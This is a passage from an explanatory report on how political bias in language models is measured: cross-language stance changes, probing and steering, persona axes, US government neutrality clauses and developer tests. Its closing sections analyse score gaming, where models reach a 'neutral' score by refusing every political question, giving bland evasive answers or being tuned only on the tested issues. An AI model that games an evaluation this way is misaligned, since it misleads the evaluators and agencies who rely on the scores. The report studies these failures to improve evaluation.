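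These scores average over dozens of propositions, which can hide changes on individual issues. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them international disputes or questions about particular countries. They first asked about each issue directly, in three wordings, and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then asked in four other ways.

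| Change to the question | Combinations of model and issue | Stance changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an argument for the other side | 216 | 45 (20.8%) |
| Adding arguments for both sides | 216 | 37 (17.1%) |
| Reversing the question | 216 | 27 (12.5%) |
| Using the local language or languages | 126 | 30 (23.8%) |

In 118 of the 216 combinations, no method changed the stance. Grok 3 Mini changed its stance on five issues, and Mistral 7B on nineteen. The figure for language is slightly inflated because disputes between countries with different languages had two translations, and a change of stance in either one counted.

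A direct comparison of the two translations shows that the model took opposite sides in 18 of 49 cases. For example, GPT-4o mini supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's claim in Turkish. Alali and colleagues suggest that a prompt in a given language makes a model rely more on texts in that language, which often favour the local side. A left–right score would probably not show this reversal, because neither country's claim is clearly left-wing or right-wing.

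*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language matters compared with the choice of model, across 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For every combination, the model wrote ten texts in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A statistical classifier trained to distinguish the texts in favour from those against then placed the neutral texts on the line between them. The average position of the neutral texts is the model's *neutral point* for that topic and language.

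Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, topic for 26% and the model for only 12%. The effect of language depended almost entirely on the topic, so an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every score in a language such as Greek. The pattern was similar across models, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh's with a correlation of 0.61.

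There are two reasons for caution. All the models received the same translated phrases, so an odd translation could have affected them all in the same way. The neutral point can also move even if the neutral texts stay the same, because the texts for and against change with the language too.

Systematic variation also made up only about 12% of the variance between single texts. The other 88% came from differences among the ten prompts within a combination, which asked for different genres and covered different aspects of the topic. Averaging ten texts raises the systematic share to about 58%, and averaging a hundred would raise it to about 93%. A screenshot of one striking answer is therefore weak evidence of a model's usual stance.

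These results and the finding that differences between models explain over 90% of the variance can both be true. Sakhawat and colleagues kept the language and propositions fixed and averaged over a whole questionnaire, while Amayuelas and colleagues looked at one topic at a time and varied the language and the writing task. A model's average position can be reliable even if its stance on a single topic, such as immigration, changes with the language.

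Some models are much more consistent than others. When Barmettler presented Swiss referendum proposals in the country's four national languages, GPT-5.4 gave consistent votes on 98% of them and Mistral Large on 50%.

### Does a questionnaire score predict behaviour?

Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether a model's questionnaire score predicts how it handles political material at work. They had 26 of the 33 models in their audit rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale. They then compared the ratings with labels from media-monitoring organisations and checked whether the questionnaire scores predicted the models' errors.

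No score was a statistically significant predictor. The p-value for the relationship between the economic axis of the Political Compass and errors on right-leaning articles was 0.855, which gives no evidence of a relationship. But the test could easily have missed a moderate one. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be significant, and about 96% of the models were in the same quadrant of the compass. The models also tended to rate neutral articles as slightly left-leaning. If a shared lean causes this error, comparing the models with one another can't reveal it.

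Debevc and colleagues addressed the lack of variety by telling models to play different political roles. These roles moved compass scores by several points, but were not the main influence on whether the models judged a text to be hate speech. The political role, its exact wording and the surrounding instructions each typically changed the estimated probability of hate speech by 0.02 to 0.14. A change of 0.14 is large enough to alter decisions about borderline texts, so political roles can matter in this task even if compass scores exaggerate their effect.

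The closest comparison between stated positions and decisions comes from Switzerland. Barmettler compared eight leading models' answers to the Smartvote questionnaire with their votes on 48 real referendum proposals. On the questionnaire, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party, but on the referendums they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire's main axis didn't predict whether it voted closer to the left or the right, although eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

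Barmettler concludes that the models behave more like "cautious civil servants" than like allies of the left. But the gap between their questionnaire and referendum results could have other explanations. The questionnaire offered four answers and the referendums only two. Some models may also have seen the referendum results during training, because the votes took place between March 2021 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side on 47 of the 48 proposals, including 92% of the close ones. A model that reproduces known results will tend to agree with parties that are often on the winning side. The study is therefore better evidence that the questionnaire score doesn't carry over to referendums than that the models are centrists.

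### Writing about political issues

The Swedish election study by Bruinsma and colleagues tests whether a model's overall profile reveals its stance on particular issues. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles across the 107 propositions. GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, differed mainly because it wrote more balanced texts. Grok stood out most on migration, crime and gender, as shown by these average stances on a scale from −2 (against the proposition) to +2 (in favour).

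| Proposition | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |

The other five models, on average, supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions. The prompts may be partly responsible. One "neutral" prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that follows the instruction will write in favour. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any neutrally worded proposition. Comparing the models is safer than interpreting each model's scores alone, because all six received the same prompts. Grok's scores were more conservative than the others'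 on both gender proposals.

Grok's average distances from the parties show little of this. Over 97 issues, it averaged 1.49 points from both the Social Democrats and the conservative Moderates. The Social Democrats were also the closest party to each of the other five models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model after correction for multiple comparisons.

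Chalmers University of Technology says in its press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models usually placed themselves in the middle of Swedish politics. The distances between the models and the parties are weak evidence for this. The researchers coded every party position as mild (−1 or +1) or strong (−2 or +2). A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on everything, so the closest party would be the one with the mildest positions, even if all those positions were on the right.

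Users can also override these defaults. When a prompt explicitly asked for an argument against a proposition, 97% to 99% of the texts contained one, depending on the model. For arguments in favour, the figure was 83% to 93%.

A *Washington Post* test from June 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), gave very different results on which models are balanced. It put more than two dozen questions about American politics to several models and limited each answer to 30 words. OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% and only the left-leaning side in 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

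Schaul also asked each model every question five times, and the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable. This tests only whether the results repeat when the questions and word limit stay the same. The shares predict individual answers better for some models than for others. Guessing that OpenAI's model would give only the left-leaning side would be right four times out of five, while the best guess for Claude, "both sides", would be right 57% of the time.

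OpenAI's model was the least balanced in this test, but GPT was the most balanced in the Swedish one, where most of its texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 propositions. Most of Gemini's were neutral on only 43. The 30-word limit may be part of the reason, since it leaves little room for a second argument. Anthropic made a similar objection, saying that Claude normally has more space for context. But Gemini fit both sides into the same limit. The tests also differed in country, language, questions and possibly model version, so we can't tell which difference reversed the order. OpenAI told Schaul it couldn't replicate the findings.

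### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Most of these tests give the model no information about the user, but ChatGPT can draw on a person's earlier conversations. Researchers at Princeton University studied the effect of this memory just before the US midterm elections, in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user's account received the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with it off.

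The researchers had two language models from different companies rate the slant of each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans), without telling them which answers had used memory. ChatGPT's answers usually differ even when the memory setting stays the same, so the researchers subtracted this usual difference from the difference between answers with memory on and off. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

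Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, which implies that it widened the gap between the answers Democrats and Republicans received by less than 0.2 points. Some individual answers changed much more. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, turning memory on changed the answer's rating from 0 to −3, and the new answer recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. These results are preliminary.

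The study tests whether a model's score changes from one user to another. An evaluator who tests the model without user history can't detect such a change. Averaging over equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans also hides it, because equal shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The Swedish researchers also left out conversation history and plan to study it next.

### The case for a stable lean

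Despite these changes, many studies find that models lean left. In the early Political Compass experiments, the two models tested with ten wordings stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant every time. Barmettler lists later studies with similar results, including three by David Rozado that together covered 15 political tests and 24 models. The lean also seems to persist over time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots, only Grok had changed significantly in response to shifting politics in Washington.

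The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because many of them share methods and models. All twelve early Political Compass studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed tested some version of GPT-3.5. If a type of questionnaire shifts models' answers to the left, repeating it won't reveal the bias.

Results from other kinds of task are therefore more valuable. Amayuelas and colleagues had a language model judge whether paired texts for and against a position were equally helpful to both sides. It rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. The imbalance was worst on gender, immigration and climate change, and it ran in the same direction for all 11 models. Two other judges found different rates of uneven pairs but agreed on the direction and the worst topics. An earlier US study, similar in design to the Swedish one, also used writing tasks and found all its models closer to the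 Democrats than to the Republicans.

Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the Swedish results look more central partly because Swedish politics is generally further to the left. If so, a model with the same stances could appear moderate in Sweden and left-wing in another country. But this can't explain the Swiss results, where the same models moved from the left towards the centre within one country when the task changed from a questionnaire to a referendum.

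## Are there a few axes inside the model, or behind its behaviour as a whole?

Some language models have a direction in their internal activity that tracks left and right in American politics. Researchers can use it to estimate where a politician stands, and can make a model's text more liberal or conservative by changing the activity along it. These models therefore represent the left–right axis, but this doesn't establish where they fall on it or whether one direction governs their stances on every issue.

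### Reading a direction

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. We can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *linear direction* in this space is a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the point's coordinate along that direction, just as a weighted sum of votes gives a party's position on an axis.

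A *linear probe* is a direction that researchers fit to known labels. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) uses legislators' NOMINATE scores as the labels. The researchers prompted three small open models to write a statement in the name of each of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2020 Congress, and recorded the activations. They fitted a separate probe to every *attention head*, a component that combines information from different parts of a text. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of these heads. They fitted each probe on half of the politicians and tested it on the other half.

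The table's figures for politicians and news outlets are rank correlations from the 32 best heads combined. A correlation of 1 means the probes put every politician or outlet in the right order.

| Model | Politicians | News outlets | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

Probes that could also use curved relationships did no better overall, and probes fitted to randomly shuffled scores reached only about 0.15.

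Much of the fit for politicians could come from recognising their party. Suppose there are two parties of equal size whose scores don't overlap. A probe that always got the party right but ordered the members of each party at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. To reach 0.87, it would need a correlation of only about 0.5 within each party. The probes may therefore be much worse at distinguishing a moderate Democrat from a left-wing one than the table suggests.

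Kim and colleagues ran a harder test by applying the same probes, without refitting them, to prompts that named 400 news outlets, such as Fox News. They compared the results with slant ratings by politically balanced panels. The correlations were 0.72 to 0.80, so the probes detected more than memorised NOMINATE scores. The result still depends on the models having learned the outlets' reputations, which are a common topic in their training text.

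### Changing a direction

To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers can *steer* the model by adding to its activations as it writes. Kim and colleagues replaced each activation list x with

x + ασθ,

where θ is the probe's direction, σ is the usual spread of the activations and α sets the strength. Positive values of α should make the text more conservative, and negative values more liberal.

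The researchers generated 1,134 short texts on nine issues with different settings, and GPT-4o rated their slant. Its ratings closely matched those of ten human raters on a sample. The last column of the table gives the correlation between α and the rated slant when they changed 64, 80 or 96 of the best heads at once. α accounts for about 14% of the variance in slant for Vicuna and about 37% for Llama. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and less so on free speech and trust in science.

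Changing the early and middle layers was effective, but changing the middle to last layers did almost nothing. A probe can therefore find information in layers where changing it barely affects what the model writes.

### Representing an axis without standing on it

Other researchers have found directions inside language models that track the latitude and longitude of places. A model can represent Oslo's latitude without having a location itself, and it can likewise represent political positions without holding them. The probes of Kim and colleagues assigned 552 positions to a single model, one for each politician it was asked to imitate.

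To find the model's "own" position, an evaluator has to decide which prompt elicits it and check that zero on the probe still marks the centre for that prompt. For example, when Kim and colleagues applied the probes to Mistral 7B's essays on policy issues, the readings suggested a possible conservative skew. But in the steering experiment, the rater found the unsteered texts of Mistral 7B and the other two models more liberal than conservative. The prompts were different, so both results could be right, each for its own texts. The probe's zero came from politicians' voting scores, so it may not mark the centre for an ordinary essay.

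The space may also change with the viewpoint a model adopts. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compares how models represent 10,000 common English words when told to adopt a liberal or a conservative perspective, and finds that adopting a viewpoint reorganises these representations. If so, we can't assume that adopting a viewpoint only moves the model along a fixed axis.

### One political direction or several?

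It is hard to tell from a probe trained on politicians whether a model has one left–right direction or a separate direction for each issue. Suppose a model has one direction for abortion, another for taxes and a third for guns. American politicians' positions on these issues mostly go together, so the sum of the three directions would predict their NOMINATE scores very well. The model could still write left-wing text about taxes and right-wing text about guns.

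Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that relying on a single political axis can confuse different concepts. They instead learn a separate direction for each political dimension from pairs of statements that take opposite sides on it.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to look for a party direction in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 18, a fitted direction gave a random Republican tweet a more Republican score than a random Democratic tweet 94.5% of the time. A simpler direction, running from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one, did so only 71.5% of the time. Tam takes this gap as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions inside the model.

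But the gap in accuracy could arise with only one axis. Suppose the parties' averages differ by 1 on each of two activations, and the standard deviation within each party is 0.5 on the first and 5 on the second. The simple direction weights both equally, so noise in the second hides most of the difference between the parties, and it ranks a pair of tweets correctly 61% of the time. A fitted direction is also a single direction, but it gets 92% right because it puts most of its weight on the less noisy activation.

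Removing the direction is a more informative test. Tam subtracted the part of the activations that lay along it and asked the model to complete sentences. The completion of a sentence about Bernie Sanders became a neutral biographical note. But the model still gave a conservative argument when completing a sentence on Medicare for All, and a left-leaning argument when completing one on repealing Obamacare. The remaining slant could come from other political directions, later layers that rebuild the signal, or a lean spread throughout the model's parameters.

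Tam also broke the activations down into 32,768 narrower features. Of the ten that mattered most for telling the parties apart, five matched recognisable political themes. One responded to Republican attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration, censorship and energy, and another to Democratic messages about voting rights. The party direction therefore at least partly combines features for specific party messages.

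It also includes things that aren't policy positions. Asked for the best places to live in the United States, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa, among others, when steered right. Steering sometimes produced invented quotations from real politicians, and it didn't always move the stance as expected. On enlarging the Supreme Court, the answer steered left described Barack Obama as opposed, while the answer steered right included an argument that a larger court would be constitutional.

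Prompts can show whether a model's answers shift separately on different political dimensions. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) tested seven models with a four-axis questionnaire. Its prompts shifted the models' scores on the economic, government and society axes far more than on the diplomatic one. In a further test, the researchers told the models to play four characters, one for each combination of left or right economics with libertarian or authoritarian views. The models got closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners than to the other two. This suggests that they link the two dimensions without treating them as one, although the test measured their answers, not their activations.

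### Consistent preferences can still have many dimensions

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for structure in models' choices. They showed each model pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made it pick the one it "preferred". They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the model chooses x over y with probability

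Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

As in the item response model, Φ converts a number into a probability. If x's mean is 1 higher than the other option's and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time.

These utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models.

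A model can have such orderly preferences without having a simple political position, because a utility function shows only that one chooser ranks everything consistently. Each of the three legislators in the earlier examples also ranks the budgets consistently, yet their positions need two dimensions. To learn how many dimensions a group needs, we have to compare its members' utilities.

Mazeika and colleagues made such a comparison using 150 US policy proposals. They calculated the utilities of language models and of more than 30 political figures and party averages, then plotted the first two principal components. The first component clearly separated left from right, and most of the language models were close together.

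However, the politicians on this map are simulations by one language model, Llama 3.3 70B. If the simulated politicians follow party lines more closely than the real ones do, one axis will describe this map better than it would describe a map of the real politicians. The simulated politicians are also further apart than the language models, so they probably influence the first component more. The map may therefore be a reasonable guide to which side of American politics the language models resemble, but a poor guide to how they differ from one another.

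Those differences may also be shrinking. More capable models had more similar utilities across the general set of outcomes, which the researchers attribute mainly to overlapping training data. If the same is true of political preferences, an axis based only on leading models will reflect smaller and smaller differences between them.

### A main axis that isn't political

Left-right is the main axis on a map of politicians, but a different axis comes first when researchers vary a model's whole character. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, at Anthropic and elsewhere, had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and swarm. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions. They averaged the activations for each role and calculated the principal components.

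The first component measures how close a role is to the helpful assistant that developers train the model to be. Evaluators and consultants are at one end, and bards and ghosts at the other. The positions of roles along this component were very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92, but they were less similar on the second component and still less on the third.

On the first component, the models' default character is only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On each of the next nine, it is at least 27% of the way in from either end. So whether the default looks extreme or moderate depends on which axis an evaluator plots.

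The researchers used a closely related direction, from the average role to the default assistant, to predict and change behaviour. The further a model was from the assistant end, the more often it gave harmful answers to a later question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers, so some variation that matters for safety lies off this axis.

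Even if the axis is an incomplete description, it can still help detect and limit harmful behaviour. The researchers stopped the models' activations from falling below a threshold on it, which cut harmful responses to prompts designed to elicit them by nearly 60% without reducing performance on other tests.

### How many dimensions do such traits need?

Recent estimates of the number of dimensions range from two to more than twenty. Lu and colleagues needed 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, to cover 70% of the variance between roles. *PersonaManifold* (2026) estimates 15 to 23 dimensions for personas in three models, well above the five in the standard "Big Five" personality scale. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) finds two dominant axes in Qwen 2.5 7B, one social and one intellectual, which match those in human judgements of personality. *Emergent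 Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an effective rank of 2.0 to 2.3 for the contrast between a reckless writer and a careful one.

These studies vary different things, and a contrast between two kinds of writer should need fewer dimensions than hundreds of unrelated characters. They also count dimensions differently, which can give different numbers for the same data. Suppose one direction has a variance of 10 and ten others have a variance of 1 each. The effective rank that *Emergent Misalignment* uses, the total variance divided by the largest, is 20/10, or 2. Covering 70% of the variance takes five components, and covering all of it takes eleven.

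Straight axes may also be the wrong way to describe personas. *PersonaManifold* finds that personas lie on a curved surface. Points on a circle, for example, differ only in their angle, but describing them takes two straight axes. Lu and colleagues likewise doubt that a single linear direction fully captures the assistant character.

We can't tell from any of these numbers how many axes we need to describe a model's politics. If only a few of the 275 roles are political, the difference between left and right will account for little of the variance, however much it matters to someone asking about immigration.

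### What capability scores can teach us

Evaluators also summarise what models can do on a single axis. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are the top two models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model can therefore rank at the top of the index without being good enough for a given job.

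Models with the same index score can also differ on particular tasks, even when the axis is good. Suppose the correlation between any two tasks is 0.8, the index perfectly measures what the tasks share, and models' scores on each task have a standard deviation of 20 points. Two models that tie on the index will typically differ by about 13 points on a single new task. The typical difference in their average scores over eleven tasks, the number in Epoch's October tests, would be about 4 points if the leftover differences were unrelated from task to task. A much larger gap would suggest that the tasks share some demand that the index largely misses.

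More specialised scores show such differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports general index scores for an earlier pair of models, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the software engineering version, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. The choice of tasks can also reverse the overall order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, despite its weakness in software engineering.

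So a general axis can rank models sensibly and still be a poor guide to a particular job. This is a useful warning for politics, but we can't infer from it how well a political axis works. Every capability benchmark has a better end, and more computing power or better training tends to raise a model's scores on most benchmarks at once, which gives capabilities a common cause. Political stances have no better end in this sense. If they are correlated in a model, the reason is more likely to be the opinions in its training text or its developer's later choices, and the pattern may differ between countries and tasks.

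Evaluators can, however, check a political axis against new questions, as Epoch checked its index against new tasks. They can take two models with the same political score and compare their stances on issues that weren't used to calculate it.

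## What do governments and developers measure, and what happens when the score becomes a target?

US federal agencies have to ask for political neutrality when they buy language models, and developers publish tests of how neutral their models are. If a contract or a company's reputation depends on a test result, the developer has a reason to improve that result and can sometimes do so without making the model more balanced.

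### Neutrality in US government contracts

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an especially destructive ideology.

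The word "intentionally" makes compliance with the ban on intentional bias hard to test. Suppose two models write equally left-leaning texts about abortion, one because its developer wanted that and the other because of its training text. The ban clearly covers only the first model, but both would get the same score on any test of their output.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells agencies how to carry out the president's policies, turned the order into purchasing rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every new contract for a language model from 11 December 2025 onward must require compliance with both principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add the requirement to existing contracts before extending them. National security systems are exempt.

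The memo asks for surprisingly little evidence. At a minimum, the vendor has to supply:

- an acceptable use policy
- a document describing the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way to report outputs that break the principles.

None of these has to include a political test. An agency that wants more can ask for the vendor's bias evaluations, such as tests with paired prompts on political topics, and for the hidden instructions the model receives. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo doesn't say what result would count as neutral. Hickok (2026) criticised it in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

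The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which takes its title from the memo, gives contracting officers a clause with a more testable definition. By default, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", which covers unintended leanings too. The contractor has to test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. If the contractor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend features or terminate the contract. The clause doesn't apply to contracts for managing and operating the department's own sites.

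A ban on disfavouring any viewpoint, taken literally, conflicts with truth-seeking. Stating that vaccines don't cause autism disfavours the view that they do. An evaluator therefore has to decide which disputes are factual before scoring a model's neutrality on the rest.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for other agencies, proposed a contract clause on AI in March 2026 and revised it in June. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles and named DEI as an example of a dogma. The June draft dropped the "commercial efforts" qualifier and required contractors to ensure compliance, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies then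 objected to the draft, including the principles, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The final clause is much less strict. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective on factual questions. They have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias.

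The government kept the right to run its own automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. The March draft had added that the government needn't disclose its benchmarks or methods.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA planned to add it to its main set of purchasing contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause is formally a deviation from GSA's normal rules, and at the end of November *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described formal rulemaking as a future step. The OMB memo remains in effect until December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise, so agencies must still put the two principles into their contracts, even though GSA's own clause barely mentions them.

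### How developers test their models

Anthropic has reported assessments of political bias for each of its models since February 2025. It uses *paired prompts*, which ask for help with the same topic from opposing political perspectives. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws, and the other for one against them. An automated version from November 2025 has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse. It combines the topics with a range of tasks that people commonly bring to a chatbot, according to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*.

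The main measure is *even-handedness*, or whether the model helps both sides with what the company calls "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Two other measures are how well the model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. In the November results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as even-handed as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a summary by Plushcap.

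Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A model's score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts an evasive answer as help.

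When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model refused fewer questions on debated political and social topics than its predecessor, and that its refusals were more balanced. But a count of refusals can miss evasive answers, because they still count as responses.

OpenAI tests something different. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025, it wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from liberal to conservative in their wording. A version of GPT-5 then graded the responses, as *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports. Particle.news lists the five categories of bias:

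- **User invalidation:** the response dismisses the user's view.
- **Escalation:** it amplifies the user's political rhetoric.
- **Personal political expression:** it presents a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** it gives one side's case and neglects the others.
- **Unwarranted refusal:** it declines a political question without good reason.

OpenAI found about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o and o3. Strongly liberal prompts drew more bias than strongly conservative ones, although The Decoder reports that the gap was smaller in GPT-5. Readers can't infer from this gap which way the answers leaned, because a biased answer to a liberal prompt might amplify the user's view or dismiss it. Distinguishing the two requires the scores for separate categories.

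OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real-world responses show political bias. The rate among political responses would be higher, because most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The evaluation leaves out answers that rely on web search.

Both companies assume a version of the American left–right axis. Windows Central reports that OpenAI took its topics partly from US party platforms, and Anthropic's test focuses on US politics. Axios also quotes Anthropic as saying that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". These tests use the axis to write the prompts but don't place the model on it. This is an important advantage over averaging a model's stances, because opposite leans don't cancel out. If a model helps the left more on one topic and the right more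 on another, both pairs count as uneven.

An average still may not show where the problems are. If a model is even-handed on 95% of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, about 68 pairs are uneven. Those pairs could be scattered over many topics or all come from just eight of the 150, and they could all favour the same side.

Paired prompts each take a side, so they also don't show how a model responds when the user hasn't asked for a particular perspective, which is what the Energy Department's clause covers. A model could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax and still give only the arguments in favour when somebody asks what a wealth tax is. In the Swedish election study, all six models usually argued whichever side the prompt asked for, but they differed in how balanced their texts were by default. An agency that wants to enforce the clause needs neutrally worded questions as well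 as paired prompts.

### Reaching zero without becoming moderate

Suppose an agency scores a model by averaging its stances across issues, with −1 for left and +1 for right. If a model takes the left position on two issues and its developer tunes it to take the right position on one of them, its score rises from −1 to 0, although it is no more moderate on either issue.

A developer doesn't have to plan this. To bring the average to zero, training has to raise the two stances by a total of 2, and the easiest way to do that depends on how hard each one is to change. Suppose that raising the first stance by a costs c₁a² and raising the second by b costs c₂b², so that large changes are disproportionately expensive. With a + b = 2, the total cost is lowest when

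a = 2c₂/(c₁ + c₂) and b = 2c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

If the two stances are equally hard to change, each moves by 1 and the model ends up at (0, 0), so tuning on the average produces real moderation. But if the first stance is nine times as hard to change, it moves by only 0.2 while the second moves by 1.8. This leaves the model at (−0.8, +0.8), nearly as far from the middle on each issue as before. The difficulty of this change is 3.6 in these units, compared with 10 for moving the model to (0, 0).

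When a model's stance on one issue is even slightly harder to change than its stance on another, training that rewards only the average would tend to push the easier stance past the middle and leave the harder one short of it, even if no one chose that result. A stance might be harder to change because it appears throughout the training text, or because it is tied to a safety rule that the developer wants to keep.

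A developer can also tune a model only on the issues in the test. Suppose a model leans left on all 100 issues that matter to an agency, and the agency tests 20 of them. If tuning makes the model balanced on those 20 and changes nothing else, its published score rises from −1 to 0, but its average over all 100 issues rises only to −0.8. A high reliability figure from before the tuning is no longer evidence that the score represents all 100 issues, because it relied on a correlation between tested and untested issues that the tuning has broken.

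Refusing to answer is an even easier way to get a good score. If a refusal counts as 0, a model that declines every political question gets a perfect score. Paired prompts have a similar problem, because a model can treat two requests equally by giving both a bland, unhelpful answer. This is a good reason to measure refusals and answer quality separately, as Anthropic does.

Developers may plausibly train on such scores. OpenAI says it built its evaluation "to test and train" its models. This is sensible, since there is little point in finding a bias and leaving it alone. But once a developer has trained a model on a set of questions, its results on them are weaker evidence of how it answers other questions.

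Government pressure could make the problem worse. An order that singles out DEI gives vendors a reason to work hardest on that subject, whatever their models do on taxes or policing. Brookings warns that pressure to please officials by making chatbots more conservative would undermine trust in them. It found that only one of seven chatbots had moved significantly, which suggests that such large shifts weren't yet common. But the researchers used quizzes that place people on a partisan scale, which could miss changes on separate issues that cancel out.

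### What else to report

These ways of reaching zero leave different traces. In the table, the original model leaned left on every issue, and refusals count as 0.

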